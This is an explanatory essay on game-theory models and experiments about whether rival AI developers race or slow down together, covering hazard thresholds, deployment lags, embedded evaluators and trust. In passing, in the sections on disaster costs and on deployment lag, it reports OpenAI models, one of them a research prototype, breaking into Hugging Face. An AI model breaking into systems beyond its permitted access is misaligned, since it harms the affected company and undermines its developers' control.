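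Having fewer developers would not guarantee safety either. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is still 53% with two labs. Even a single merged developer would bear only part of the harm from an accident. And two companies that trust each other enough to slow down together might also agree to raise prices.

Starting with a small agreement and letting it grow may be a better way to use the advantage of small numbers. Weber tested this with the minimum-effort game. Five groups that began with 12 players all collapsed to the lowest possible choice. Nine other groups began as pairs and grew to 12, almost always by one player at a time, and each newcomer had seen how the group had played so far. Five of the nine kept the lowest choice in the group at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those five reached 7. In three more groups, newcomers had not seen the earlier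 rounds, and all three collapsed before they reached 12 players.

In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and let groups merge. Most of their experiments produced large groups whose members cooperated fully.

Two or three developers could start the same way, by agreeing on something modest such as incident reports, and admit others once the agreement had a visible record. This seems more promising than waiting for all seven to sign at once. But developers outside a pacing agreement would keep building, whereas Weber's newcomers sat quietly until their turn came. Yang and colleagues' players could also walk away from a partner they didn't trust, while members of a pacing agreement could not escape the danger from outside developers by refusing to deal with them.

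## When does slowing down pay for a profit-seeking firm?

Slowing down may pay even for a firm that cares only about profit, if racing could cause a disaster that ended its profits. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how dangerous a race between two such firms has to be before they slow down without a government's help.

### A race against safety as well as a rival

In this model, each firm chooses at every moment a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest it can go). Its capability is its total progress so far. Safety, which covers research on controlling AI and society's preparations for it, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Pacing means developing at speed g, so that capability advances as fast as safety.

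There is no danger while neither firm is ahead of safety. Once the leading firm gets ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits permanently. The chance of a disaster at any moment depends on how far ahead of safety the leader is. A pause doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up with the leader's existing models.

When a firm develops at full speed, its own profit grows at rate α and its rival's profit shrinks at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both develop at full speed. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r, which is higher for more impatient firms.

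Suppose, for illustration, that α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with time measured in decades. A firm's own development raises its profit by 20% a year, its rival's development lowers it by 10% a year, and the firm discounts future profits by 30% a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year until disaster strikes, whereas if both pace, their profits grow by 5% a year with no danger of disaster.

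### Three levels of danger

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same no matter how far the leader is ahead of safety. Under this assumption, two firms that start level with each other and with safety have these payoffs.

- Both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400
- Both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + hazard) = 1/(2 + hazard)

A payoff of 0.400 is worth four years of profit at the starting rate. The table also gives the payoffs, under the same assumptions, when one firm always races and the other always paces.

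| | Hazard 0.3 (3% a year) | Hazard 0.7 (7% a year) | Hazard 1.2 (12% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pace** | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| **Both race** | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.313 |
| **Races while the rival paces** | 0.556 | 0.455 | 0.370 |
| **Paces while the rival races** | 0.303 | 0.270 | 0.238 |
| **Game if speeds are fixed for good** | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

Real firms can watch each other and change speed, so Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's choice depends on both firms' current positions and the current level of safety. That choice must also be the firm's best one from every position it might reach. The result depends on two boundaries.

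Permanent pacing is impossible when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. This threshold equals the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. A firm can always get at least the racing payoff by going at full speed, because the worst its rival can do is race too. At a hazard of 0.3, the racing payoff is 0.435, so the firm won't stay in a pacing agreement worth 0.400.

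When the hazard is between 0.5 and (1 − g)α, which is 1.0, pacing and racing are both equilibria. At a hazard of 0.7, each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.370 if both race. A firm could get 0.455 by racing while its rival kept pacing, but in the pacing equilibrium a firm that falls behind immediately races to catch up, so the firm that broke away gains no lead and ends up with 0.370. The threat of catching up deters a firm only if its rival would see the breakaway, which it might not if the new model stayed inside the company. Racing is also an equilibrium because a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does best by racing too.

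When the hazard is above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation no longer is. A leader that slows to speed g alone gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, more than it would in a joint slowdown, because its rival is still racing and reducing its profit. In return, it removes all the danger until the rival catches up. If the rival is too far behind to ever catch up, a leader that paces alone gets 1/(r + β − gα), or 0.333. At a hazard of 1.2, it would get only 0.313 by racing.

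A firm that is level with its rival can't remove the danger by slowing down alone, because the rival would pass it and bring the danger back. So even in the most dangerous regime, only a leader has this reason to slow down alone.

The faster a firm's profits are growing, the more danger it will accept. If its own development raised its profit by 100% a year and its rival's development lowered that profit by 50%, the boundaries would be hazards of 25% and 50% a year. Amodei and Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, but a 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is a hazard of about 1% a year. On those figures, two firms that cared only about profit would race. They might slow down if most of the danger fell within a few months, or if lesser disasters that could also ruin them were much more likely.

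### A leader that slows alone

Fudenberg and Koh also consider danger that starts at zero and rises steadily as the leader gets further ahead of safety. To compare this case with the boundaries, they calculate an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line worth the same as it is under the rising danger. In their example, with α, β, r and g as before, the effective hazard is 0.9, so pacing and racing are both equilibria.

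The leader is level with safety and 0.1 units ahead of its rival, which is one year of full-speed work if a unit is ten years. If the leader paces while the rival races, the leader gets two safe years but loses its lead by the end of them. If it then has to start racing again, its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

If the rival starts pacing when it catches up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader. The leader therefore risks losing 1.5% of its payoff for a chance to gain about 7%. It should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will reciprocate. It needs much less trust than the firms in the earlier one-off game did, because it can start racing again if the rival doesn't slow down.

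In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that is close enough to safety waits while its rival develops at full speed, until the two are level. In AI, this would mean that the leading developers slowed down first and let the others catch up. The leaders might find that hard to accept, especially if they considered their rivals less careful.

A slowdown also has to begin early enough. Suppose both firms are level with each other but already ahead of safety research. If they pause, they give up profit growth and remain in danger until safety research catches up. With the constant hazard of 0.7, the formulas imply that they will pause only if the wait is less than about eight months, and otherwise do better to race forever. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit rises to about 22 months. If AI models are already far ahead of safety research, even very great danger may not make profit-seeking firms pause.

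### What favours pacing

Faster progress in safety makes pacing more attractive because the firms can develop faster without danger. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.25 and 0.5. Pacing then becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.3, and racing in every situation stops being one at a hazard of 0.7. But even when safety progress nearly keeps up with full-speed development, racing remains an equilibrium if the danger rises steadily, and slowly enough, with the leader's distance from safety.

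A higher hazard at every distance from safety also favours pacing. Patience does too if the danger grows during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, greater danger. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the boundaries. In the example with rising danger, the effective hazard was 0.9 at a discount rate of 3. It would be 1.12 at a rate of 2, above the upper boundary, and 0.47 at a rate of 7, below the lower one. Patient firms could therefore pace while impatient ones, perhaps under pressure from investors, race to develop the same technology.

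### What threats can and cannot do

In the equilibria so far, firms do not punish past behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh then let firms use grim trigger, a strategy that punishes any deviation permanently. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, grim trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when every firm values pacing at least as much as racing at every stage.

Unlike the cheat in the earlier repeated game, a firm that breaks away here gets no period of extra profit before its rival responds. With the profits in the example, grim trigger therefore works only when the hazard is at least 0.5, and at those levels pacing was already an equilibrium without it. Threats cannot sustain permanent pacing at a lower hazard.

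Firms do need to be able to restart. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops cannot start again, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. With α at 2, firms in their model keep racing unless the hazard reaches 2.0. If firms can restart, a pause can hold once the hazard reaches about 1.0, even when safety barely advances. A developer that keeps its research team together during a pause can therefore deter cheating better than one that lets the team go, although it can also cheat more easily.

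When the danger is low, firms might still look for a compromise, such as pacing for a while or letting one firm get ahead first. Such compromises are impossible if the firms also discount the future heavily enough, which requires

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

When danger is low and firms discount the future heavily, two firms that start level with safety race in every equilibrium. Each firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff, so any equilibrium must give the two firms at least twice that amount in total. Only racing together provides that total, because low danger means any delay loses money, and heavy discounting makes the profit from a future lead worth too little to make up the loss.

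With α at 2 and β at 1, the theorem leaves racing as the only outcome if the discount rate and the hazard add up to more than 5. In the main example they add up to only 3.3, with a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.3. Permanent pacing is still impossible there, but the theorem doesn't exclude a compromise. If the discount rate were 5, the total would be 5.3 and racing would be the only outcome.

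Whether the firms slow down depends on the danger they perceive. If both believed the hazard was 0.3 when it was really 0.7, they would race and have about a 50% chance of disaster within ten years.

More patient firms may earn more by agreeing to take turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show this for the case where pacing and racing are both equilibria, the hazard is constant, and r plus the hazard is less than α. But taking turns puts the firms ahead of safety, so they earn the extra profit by accepting a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

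### How well do the assumptions fit AI developers?

Both firms in the model know the hazard, but AI developers can only guess it, and that uncertainty can make a profit-seeking firm less careful. In the example, firms that are sure the hazard is 0.6 prefer pacing, because racing is worth only 0.385. If they instead think the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, which also averages 0.6, racing is worth 0.406, so they race. They gain a lot of growth if there is no danger, and they can lose no more than their own future profits if there is a great deal. Better measurement of the danger could therefore help an agreement even if it didn't raise anyone's average estimate.

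The assumption that a disaster ends both firms' profits also makes pacing easier. If each disaster cost both firms half their profits and they then carried on as before, it would deter them only half as much. A hazard of 0.7 would have the same effect as 0.35 does under the original assumption, which is too low for pacing. The break-in at Hugging Face interrupted OpenAI's training without ending its business, so a firm that expected only incidents like that would have little reason to slow down.

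If a firm believes it cannot prevent a disaster, it may not slow down even when that disaster would ruin everyone, as in Tan's suicide region. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, greater danger gives firms more reason to hold back, because a leader can remove the danger for a time by slowing down, and its rival may then slow down too. This second model fits companies better as long as they can see and respond to each other's moves, but Tan's may fit the last few weeks before a decisive breakthrough.

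With only two firms and no outsider, a leader that slows to the safety line makes everyone safe until its rival catches up. In Gan's three-lab model, a lab that slows down removes only its own part of the danger, and it would have borne only a third of that part itself. At the racing speed, a lab acting alone would accept another month of delay only if the delay removed as much danger as a month at a hazard of 8.3% would add. If all three labs followed a common rule, that threshold would be 0.25%.

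A rival outside the agreement limits how long the firms can slow down without losing their lead. If the American developers slowed to half speed while a Chinese rival three to seven months behind continued at full speed, the rival would catch up in six to 14 months, twice as long as if the Americans had stopped completely.

Firms in the model also cannot speed up safety progress. Real developers can pay for more safety research, but once they share the results, they help their rivals as much as themselves. They also have less left to spend on speed, as in the budget model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. And if safety research becomes more productive, developers may respond by going faster. In one of Gan's examples, safety research becomes 25% more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.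 Across Gan's examples of more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

Requiring more safety work has a similar drawback. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If the labs also faced a common limit on research, the chance would fall to 4.1%. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, firms also speed up when safety improves, but only as fast as safety advances, so they stay out of danger.

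Neither firm in the model cares about harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of society's losses. Suppose a disaster cost each firm an additional four years of its current profit, about what a pacing firm is worth in the example. Racing together would then be more profitable than pacing together only at hazards below 0.25, instead of 0.5. If the extra loss were ten times as large, that threshold would fall below 0.05, or half a per cent a year.

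Courts or legislators could impose such a cost by making developers liable for the harm they cause. In Tan's two-player race, liability removes the incentive to deploy at an expected loss once it at least equals both players' combined loss. Nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster, but Tan argues that the prospect of paying should still deter a firm, because it cannot know in advance whether it would survive a disaster its AI caused. Liability would probably help most with accidents that leave the company solvent, because the threat to its own profits deters it least in those cases.

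## What happens when rivals cannot see or trust each other?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can keep pacing partly because each sees at once when the other speeds up. Real developers see one another's released models, but a company may have a new model for months before releasing it. The deployment lag is the time between when a firm builds a capability internally and when its rivals can see it. The longer the lag, the further ahead a firm can get before anyone responds.

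### A lead that rivals discover too late

Fudenberg and Koh add this lag to their model by supposing that each new capability becomes public, and starts to earn profit or cause danger, only after a fixed time L. If one of two pacing firms secretly starts to race, its rival keeps pacing for a time L before it notices and races too. By then the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for good because its rival can at best match its speed.

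In the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5, a constant hazard of 0.7 and a time unit of ten years, keeping to the agreed pace is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.370 if the rival notices at once, 0.387 if it notices after a year and 0.411 if it notices after three years. The two choices are worth about the same if the rival notices after two years. By then the cheater is ahead by the equivalent of a year of full-speed work, which makes its profits about 10% higher than in a race between equals.

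Fudenberg and Koh prove that there is a longest lag at which pacing can survive, L*, but do not put a number on it. With a constant hazard λ, their formulas give

L* = (1/a) × ln[(1/a − 1/b)/(1/a − P)],

where b = r − α + β + λ and a = b − β(1 − g). Here P is the value of pacing, 1/b is the value of an open race, and 1/a is the value of racing against a rival that never notices.

The next table shows this calculation for the example. The last column describes an industry in which everything happens five times as fast. In that industry, a firm's own development raises its profit by 100% a year, a hazard of 0.7 means 35% a year, and firms are five times as impatient.

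| Hazard per unit of time | Longest lag, in units | If a unit is ten years | If a unit is two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0 | No lag | No lag |
| **0.6** | 0.09 | 11 months | 2 months |
| **0.7** | 0.20 | 2 years | 5 months |
| **0.8** | 0.35 | 3.5 years | 8 months |
| **0.9** | 0.61 | 6 years | 15 months |
| **1.0 or more** | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Above a hazard of 1.0, a firm would not race even if its rival never found out, so secrecy does not harm an agreement. Between 0.5 and 1.0, firms refrain from racing only because they expect their rivals to respond, so secrecy can destroy an agreement in the range where firms need one most. Racing also remains an equilibrium, however short the lag.

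Two of the example's assumptions are doubtful for AI developers. The first is that an unreleased model does no harm, but one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype. If a model becomes dangerous when a firm builds it but profitable only when the firm releases it, cheating is less attractive than the table implies. The second assumption is that a cheat gains only the work it does during the lag. A developer whose secret model speeds up its research could gain much more, which would make cheating more attractive and shorten the longest safe lag.

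### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

Fudenberg and Koh base the lag on a May 2026 report by METR about the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Better data on the gap came out in December, when Kaplan (2026) published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the developer trains it further, and lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI, which had published its own figures in November.

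*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's charts end with three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. None was public on 5 December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's measure of overall capability. OpenAI's curve also ends with an unreleased model from November.

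So both leading developers had models that were better, or at least newer, than any their rivals could test. The dates suggest a lag of a few weeks to four months, but they are only a rough guide because a company may abandon a model or turn it into a later product. A model that has stayed internal since August therefore need not represent a four-month lead. In the faster industry in the table, a four-month lag would rule out pacing at a hazard of 30% a year but not at 35%.

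These figures come from companies that chose to publish them while racing openly. Kaplan notes that developers rarely share such data, and a company breaking an agreement would have a strong reason to withhold it. It could also keep its best model internal for longer than usual. That would delay income, but a company that wanted the model mainly for its own research might accept the delay. Pretraining loss would also understate progress, because it does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

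### What evaluators can do about the lag

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to this kind of inspection, since it lets rivals learn of a breach before the new model comes out. In the faster industry, pacing with a six-month lag requires a hazard of at least 37% a year. If evaluators cut the lag to one month, the minimum falls to 27%, close to the 25% required with no lag.

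Most outside testing so far could not have done this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo does such testing and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Even so, a test just before release shortens the lag by days or weeks at best.

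Developers have begun to give evaluators access earlier, but an evaluator may still be unable to tell rivals much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on evidence it could not show.

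That might be enough for a pacing agreement, because rivals need to know whether a company is keeping to the agreed speed, not how its models work. Interpreting the evidence is a harder problem. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible meanings, and neither METR nor Anthropic's own researchers were sure how to put it together. An evaluator who sees a suspicious project in March may not be confident enough to report a breach until June, so rivals would learn of it three months late, despite the evaluator's access.

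Rivals might detect a broken pause sooner by monitoring what goes into research than by waiting for new models, because a company would have to move computing power into research before it had a better model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic produced the first figures itself but plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

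### When a firm that stops cannot start again

Inspectors can show that a rival has held back so far, but a firm deciding whether to stop must also guess what the rival will do next. A wrong guess does the firm more harm if stopping is permanent. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, treats stopping as permanent. In that model, the danger ends when the last firm stops, and both firms then keep earning from what they have built.

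If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its only rival had never started. The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop too. A firm that believes this is keen to continue because it expects all further progress to increase its lead. Once the danger outweighs even the hope of a larger lead, either firm can stop and count on the other to follow, as explained earlier.

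Competition can make a large difference between those limits. In one example, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises as the technology advances. If a unit of time is a year, a firm with no serious rival stops after 1.9 years, when the hazard is 43% a year and the chance that a disaster has already happened is 44%. Two evenly matched firms can go on for 3.5 years, when the hazard is 80% a year and that chance is 78%. The matched firms go further because each can still win a lot of the other's share, whereas a firm far ahead already has most of the prize.

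The upper limit can fail when firms are slow to see each other stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving, and it remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, and disaster is then certain.

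How long is long enough depends mostly on patience. Suppose a firm's own development raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's development lowers it by 25% a year, and it discounts the future by 10% a year. Racing has a hazard of 100% a year, so a disaster comes after one year on average. Measured in years of current profit, a firm can expect

- 10.0 if both firms stop now;
- 1.2 if both race for ever;
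- 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does.

By stopping first, a firm risks less than half a year's profit for a chance to gain almost nine years' worth. It should stop first unless news of the stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach its rival. If the firms discounted the future by 100% a year, that limit would fall to 18 months. Even when news takes longer than these limits, there are other equilibria in which both firms stop.

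Faster news rules out an endless race but creates another problem, because each firm would rather stop second. When news takes six months, a firm that stops first can expect 6.3 years of profit, while a firm whose rival has just stopped can expect 8.1, because it keeps improving until it hears. Each may therefore wait for the other to stop. With a delay of one month, the advantage of stopping second falls from 1.8 years of profit to about 0.5. Each firm loses about 0.6 years of profit for every month both continue, so neither has reason to hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot of the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

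All this assumes that stopping removes the danger. If a technology stays dangerous once it exists, stopping avoids only the danger that further development would have added. Suppose another year of work would add 30 percentage points to the annual hazard. By Fudenberg and Koh's rule, a firm with the same profit growth and discount rate would stop if the existing hazard were 20% a year but continue if it were 70%, because it would then have so little future left to protect that the extra danger would hardly matter to it.

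### A rival that might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop if stopping were in the rival's interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a "crazy type", which never stops, whatever it sees. Trust is then the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. Because this is a belief about what kind of firm the rival is, inspecting the rival's current projects can't show whether it is correct.

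A rational rival can also behave like a crazy type. A developer that thought the danger was tiny would never stop, and one whose investors refused to let it stop might not either. Feuds between chief executives matter here to the extent that they make each think the other will never stop.

Two rational firms can either stop together on an understood date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Both ways require some trust, but for different reasons.

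A firm that is supposed to stop together with its rival is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the rival has stopped. Waiting prolongs the danger if the rival is rational, but it saves the firm from stopping alone if the rival is crazy. The sooner the firm can learn whether its rival has stopped, the less danger waiting adds, so the firm must trust its rival more to stop without proof.

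A firm that stops first must act without such proof. It gains if its rival is rational and hears of the stop before a disaster happens. Faster news makes the rival more likely to hear in time, so the firm needs less trust to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the following results for the profits and hazard in the last example. The last column is for a firm that thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational.

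| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 years** | 7.5% | 24% | Stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria |
| **1 year** | 12% | 11% | Both firms always race for ever |
| **3 months** | 29% | 6% | Two rational firms race for ever at most 56% of the time |

As news about rivals arrives faster, firms first lose the chance to stop and later regain it. When news takes three years, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped will probably suffer a disaster first, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. When news takes a year, waiting is attractive enough that firms won't stop together on that date, but a firm that stopped first would still wait too long for its rival to respond. At this level of trust, stopping together fails once the average delay is below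 about 28 months, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when it is below about seven months.

In this example, faster news can do such harm only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, the gap disappears because stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together fails. At 50% trust and a delay of three months, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most 0.5%.

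These thresholds look low because the example makes racing extremely dangerous and a joint stop extremely valuable. If the hazard of racing were 60% a year instead of 100%, faster news could do harm when trust was between about 34% and 42%. Real rivals might easily have that little trust in each other. Small improvements in monitoring would then not always make an agreement safer. Halving a two-year delay may do more harm than good, while cutting it to a few weeks may save the agreement.

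Trust also falls while a company waits for proof that its rival has stopped. Suppose a company starts out 50% sure that its rival is rational, and expects a rational rival to stop today. If news of a stop takes six months on average to arrive and the company has heard nothing after a year, it should be only 12% sure that the rival is rational. Real silence is even harder to interpret, because a company that has stopped may look from outside just like one that is training in secret. A company can prove that it has a new model by releasing it, but a company that has stopped has nothing to release. Inspectors would help most by confirming quickly that a company has stopped.

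A firm loses less by trusting a rival wrongly if it can start racing again, as real developers could during a short pause. That is why a 17% chance of a favourable response was enough for the leader in the earlier example.

### Why more information raised the risk in an older model

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can run a greater risk of disaster when they know everyone's skill. From this they learn only who is ahead, and each team chooses how safe to be only once, so no team can respond to another's carelessness.

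In the model with a deployment lag, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. A firm tempted to cheat can expect to lose its advantage, because a rival that fell behind would find out and hurry. More information can therefore only help pacing in that model. In *Racing to Ruin*, more information can hurt again even though firms can respond, because a firm that doubts its rival may wait if it expects good information.

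A pacing agreement would therefore benefit from separating information about who is complying from information about who is ahead. A report that every company had kept to the agreed speed would reassure rivals without revealing to any of them that it was narrowly behind. Something like this was still possible after Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment, which removed technical details but kept the main conclusions. The published loss curves could help rivals check whether OpenAI or Anthropic had slowed down, but they also reveal that each has an unreleased model, which gives everyone else a reason to hurry.

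## How do people behave when they play a race in an experiment?

In the models so far, a firm's payoffs determine what it does. People may follow payoffs less closely, and may copy a rival, panic when they fall behind, or cheat even when cheating costs them money. Researchers have looked for such behaviour in an online race between imaginary companies, in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and in role-play games about the future of AI.

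### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people played a race in pairs, with each player running a company. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

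A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players who finished level shared the prize.

Only the winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

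The table gives the average payoffs to players who make the same choice in every round. The last two rows compare the unsafe play that the researchers' evolutionary model predicts, as reported by Pham and colleagues, with people's actual unsafe play from the second round on.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe against a safe rival (T)** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
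| **Both safe (R)** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both unsafe (P)** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Safe against an unsafe rival (S)** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Game** | Deadlock | Assurance game | Assurance game |
| **Unsafe choices, predicted** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **Unsafe choices, observed** | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The researchers preregistered a test of whether people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference, even though the payoffs in the two groups were very different. To prefer always playing safe over always playing unsafe, a player in the 60% group needed to be 68% confident that their rival would play safe, while a player in the 90% group needed to be only 3% confident.

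That comparison makes the players look more careless than they were, because they could also mix the two choices. Even in the 90% group, someone who was unsafe in one round of nine against a careful rival would win the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. The rival can answer with two unsafe rounds, the first player with three, and so on. The evolutionary model allows only four simple strategies, which leave out most of this escalation. It fits the observed choices best when success has only a weak influence on which strategies the simulated players copy.

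People in the 10% group were somewhat less careful than the others, but this is weak evidence that they responded to risk. The researchers added that group later, after people had not behaved as the original model predicted. It also had a larger share of South Africans, at 69%, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. After the researchers adjusted for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

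### Copying the rival

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. A player who would otherwise choose unsafely 45% of the time would then do so about 66% of the time.

Players who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later, although the link weakened once the researchers took the rival's moves into account. A player's taste for gambling, which the researchers measured before the race, predicted almost nothing about how that player behaved.

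The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, players who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe than players who were ahead. This difference is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind is in the opposite direction.

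The researchers found all these patterns by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The patterns also leave most behaviour unexplained. When Pham and colleagues tried to predict people's next choices from the previous moves, the gap between the players, the risk and the round number, they scored 54% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

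Still, developers could plausibly copy their rivals as these players did, which could help or hurt an agreement. If they do, one company's visible shortcut will spread to others, but so will visible restraint. However, the players had no agreement to keep and could not talk or make promises. Their unsafe choices also endangered nobody else.

### Cooperation in repeated dilemmas

Economists have much better evidence on when copying leads to cooperation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), 266 students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each game had a fixed chance of continuing after every round, which acts as a discount factor. When a game ended, each student started another with a new partner.

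A student earned 50 points by defecting while the partner cooperated, 25 if both defected, and 12 by cooperating while the partner defected. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, so defecting on a cooperative partner gained an extra 18, 10 or 2 points. The third column of the table shows how confident a student must be that the partner is following grim trigger, rather than defecting in every round, for cooperation to be worth trying.

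| Chance of another round | Gain from defecting | Confidence needed | Students who cooperated in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 18 | Cooperation never pays | 10% |
| **50%** | 10 | 72% | 19% |
| **50%** | 2 | 38% | 39% |
| **75%** | 18 | 81% | 26% |
| **75%** | 10 | 27% | 61% |
| **75%** | 2 | 16% | 85% |

Students cooperated more when the game had a longer future and when defecting was less tempting. Cooperation was an equilibrium in five of the six cases, but most students still defected in three of those five. An agreement that could hold in theory may therefore fail in practice if it requires a lot of trust.

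*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. Across laboratories and payoffs, people cooperated less when they could gain more by defecting, and when they would lose more if they cooperated and the other player defected.

People cooperate less when they would lose more from being cheated, even though the standard condition for grim trigger ignores that loss. In two of the pooled experiments, the chance of another round was 7/8 and the temptation to cheat was fairly similar, but the loss from being cheated was about ten times as large in one as in the other. By the seventh game, 86% of people cooperated in the first round where the loss was small, and about a third did where it was large. Only 20 people played the version with the large loss, but the pooled data show the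 same pattern.

People also had to see cooperation succeed or fail many times before the chance of another round made much difference to them. For one typical set of payoffs, the survey estimates that raising that chance from about 10% to 90% would lift cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth.

Developers will not get 15 attempts at a pacing agreement. Their executives may understand the incentives better than students do in their first game, but they will know just as little about how their rivals will play. Smaller agreements could give them some practice. In the pooled data, people whose last partner had started by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. But a broken promise about incident reports could also make later talks about pacing harder.

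In 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which the survey reports strategies, most players used one of three simple ones: always defecting, grim trigger or tit for tat. This gives some support to the theory of repeated games, since two of the three punish defection. It also means that a company relying on its rivals' goodwill should expect some of them to defect from the start.

### Role-playing the AI race

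In role-play games, players can negotiate, sign treaties and break them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, held between 2020 and 2024. Teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, teams divide their researchers and computing power among projects and take up to two other actions, such as poaching staff or proposing a treaty. They can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

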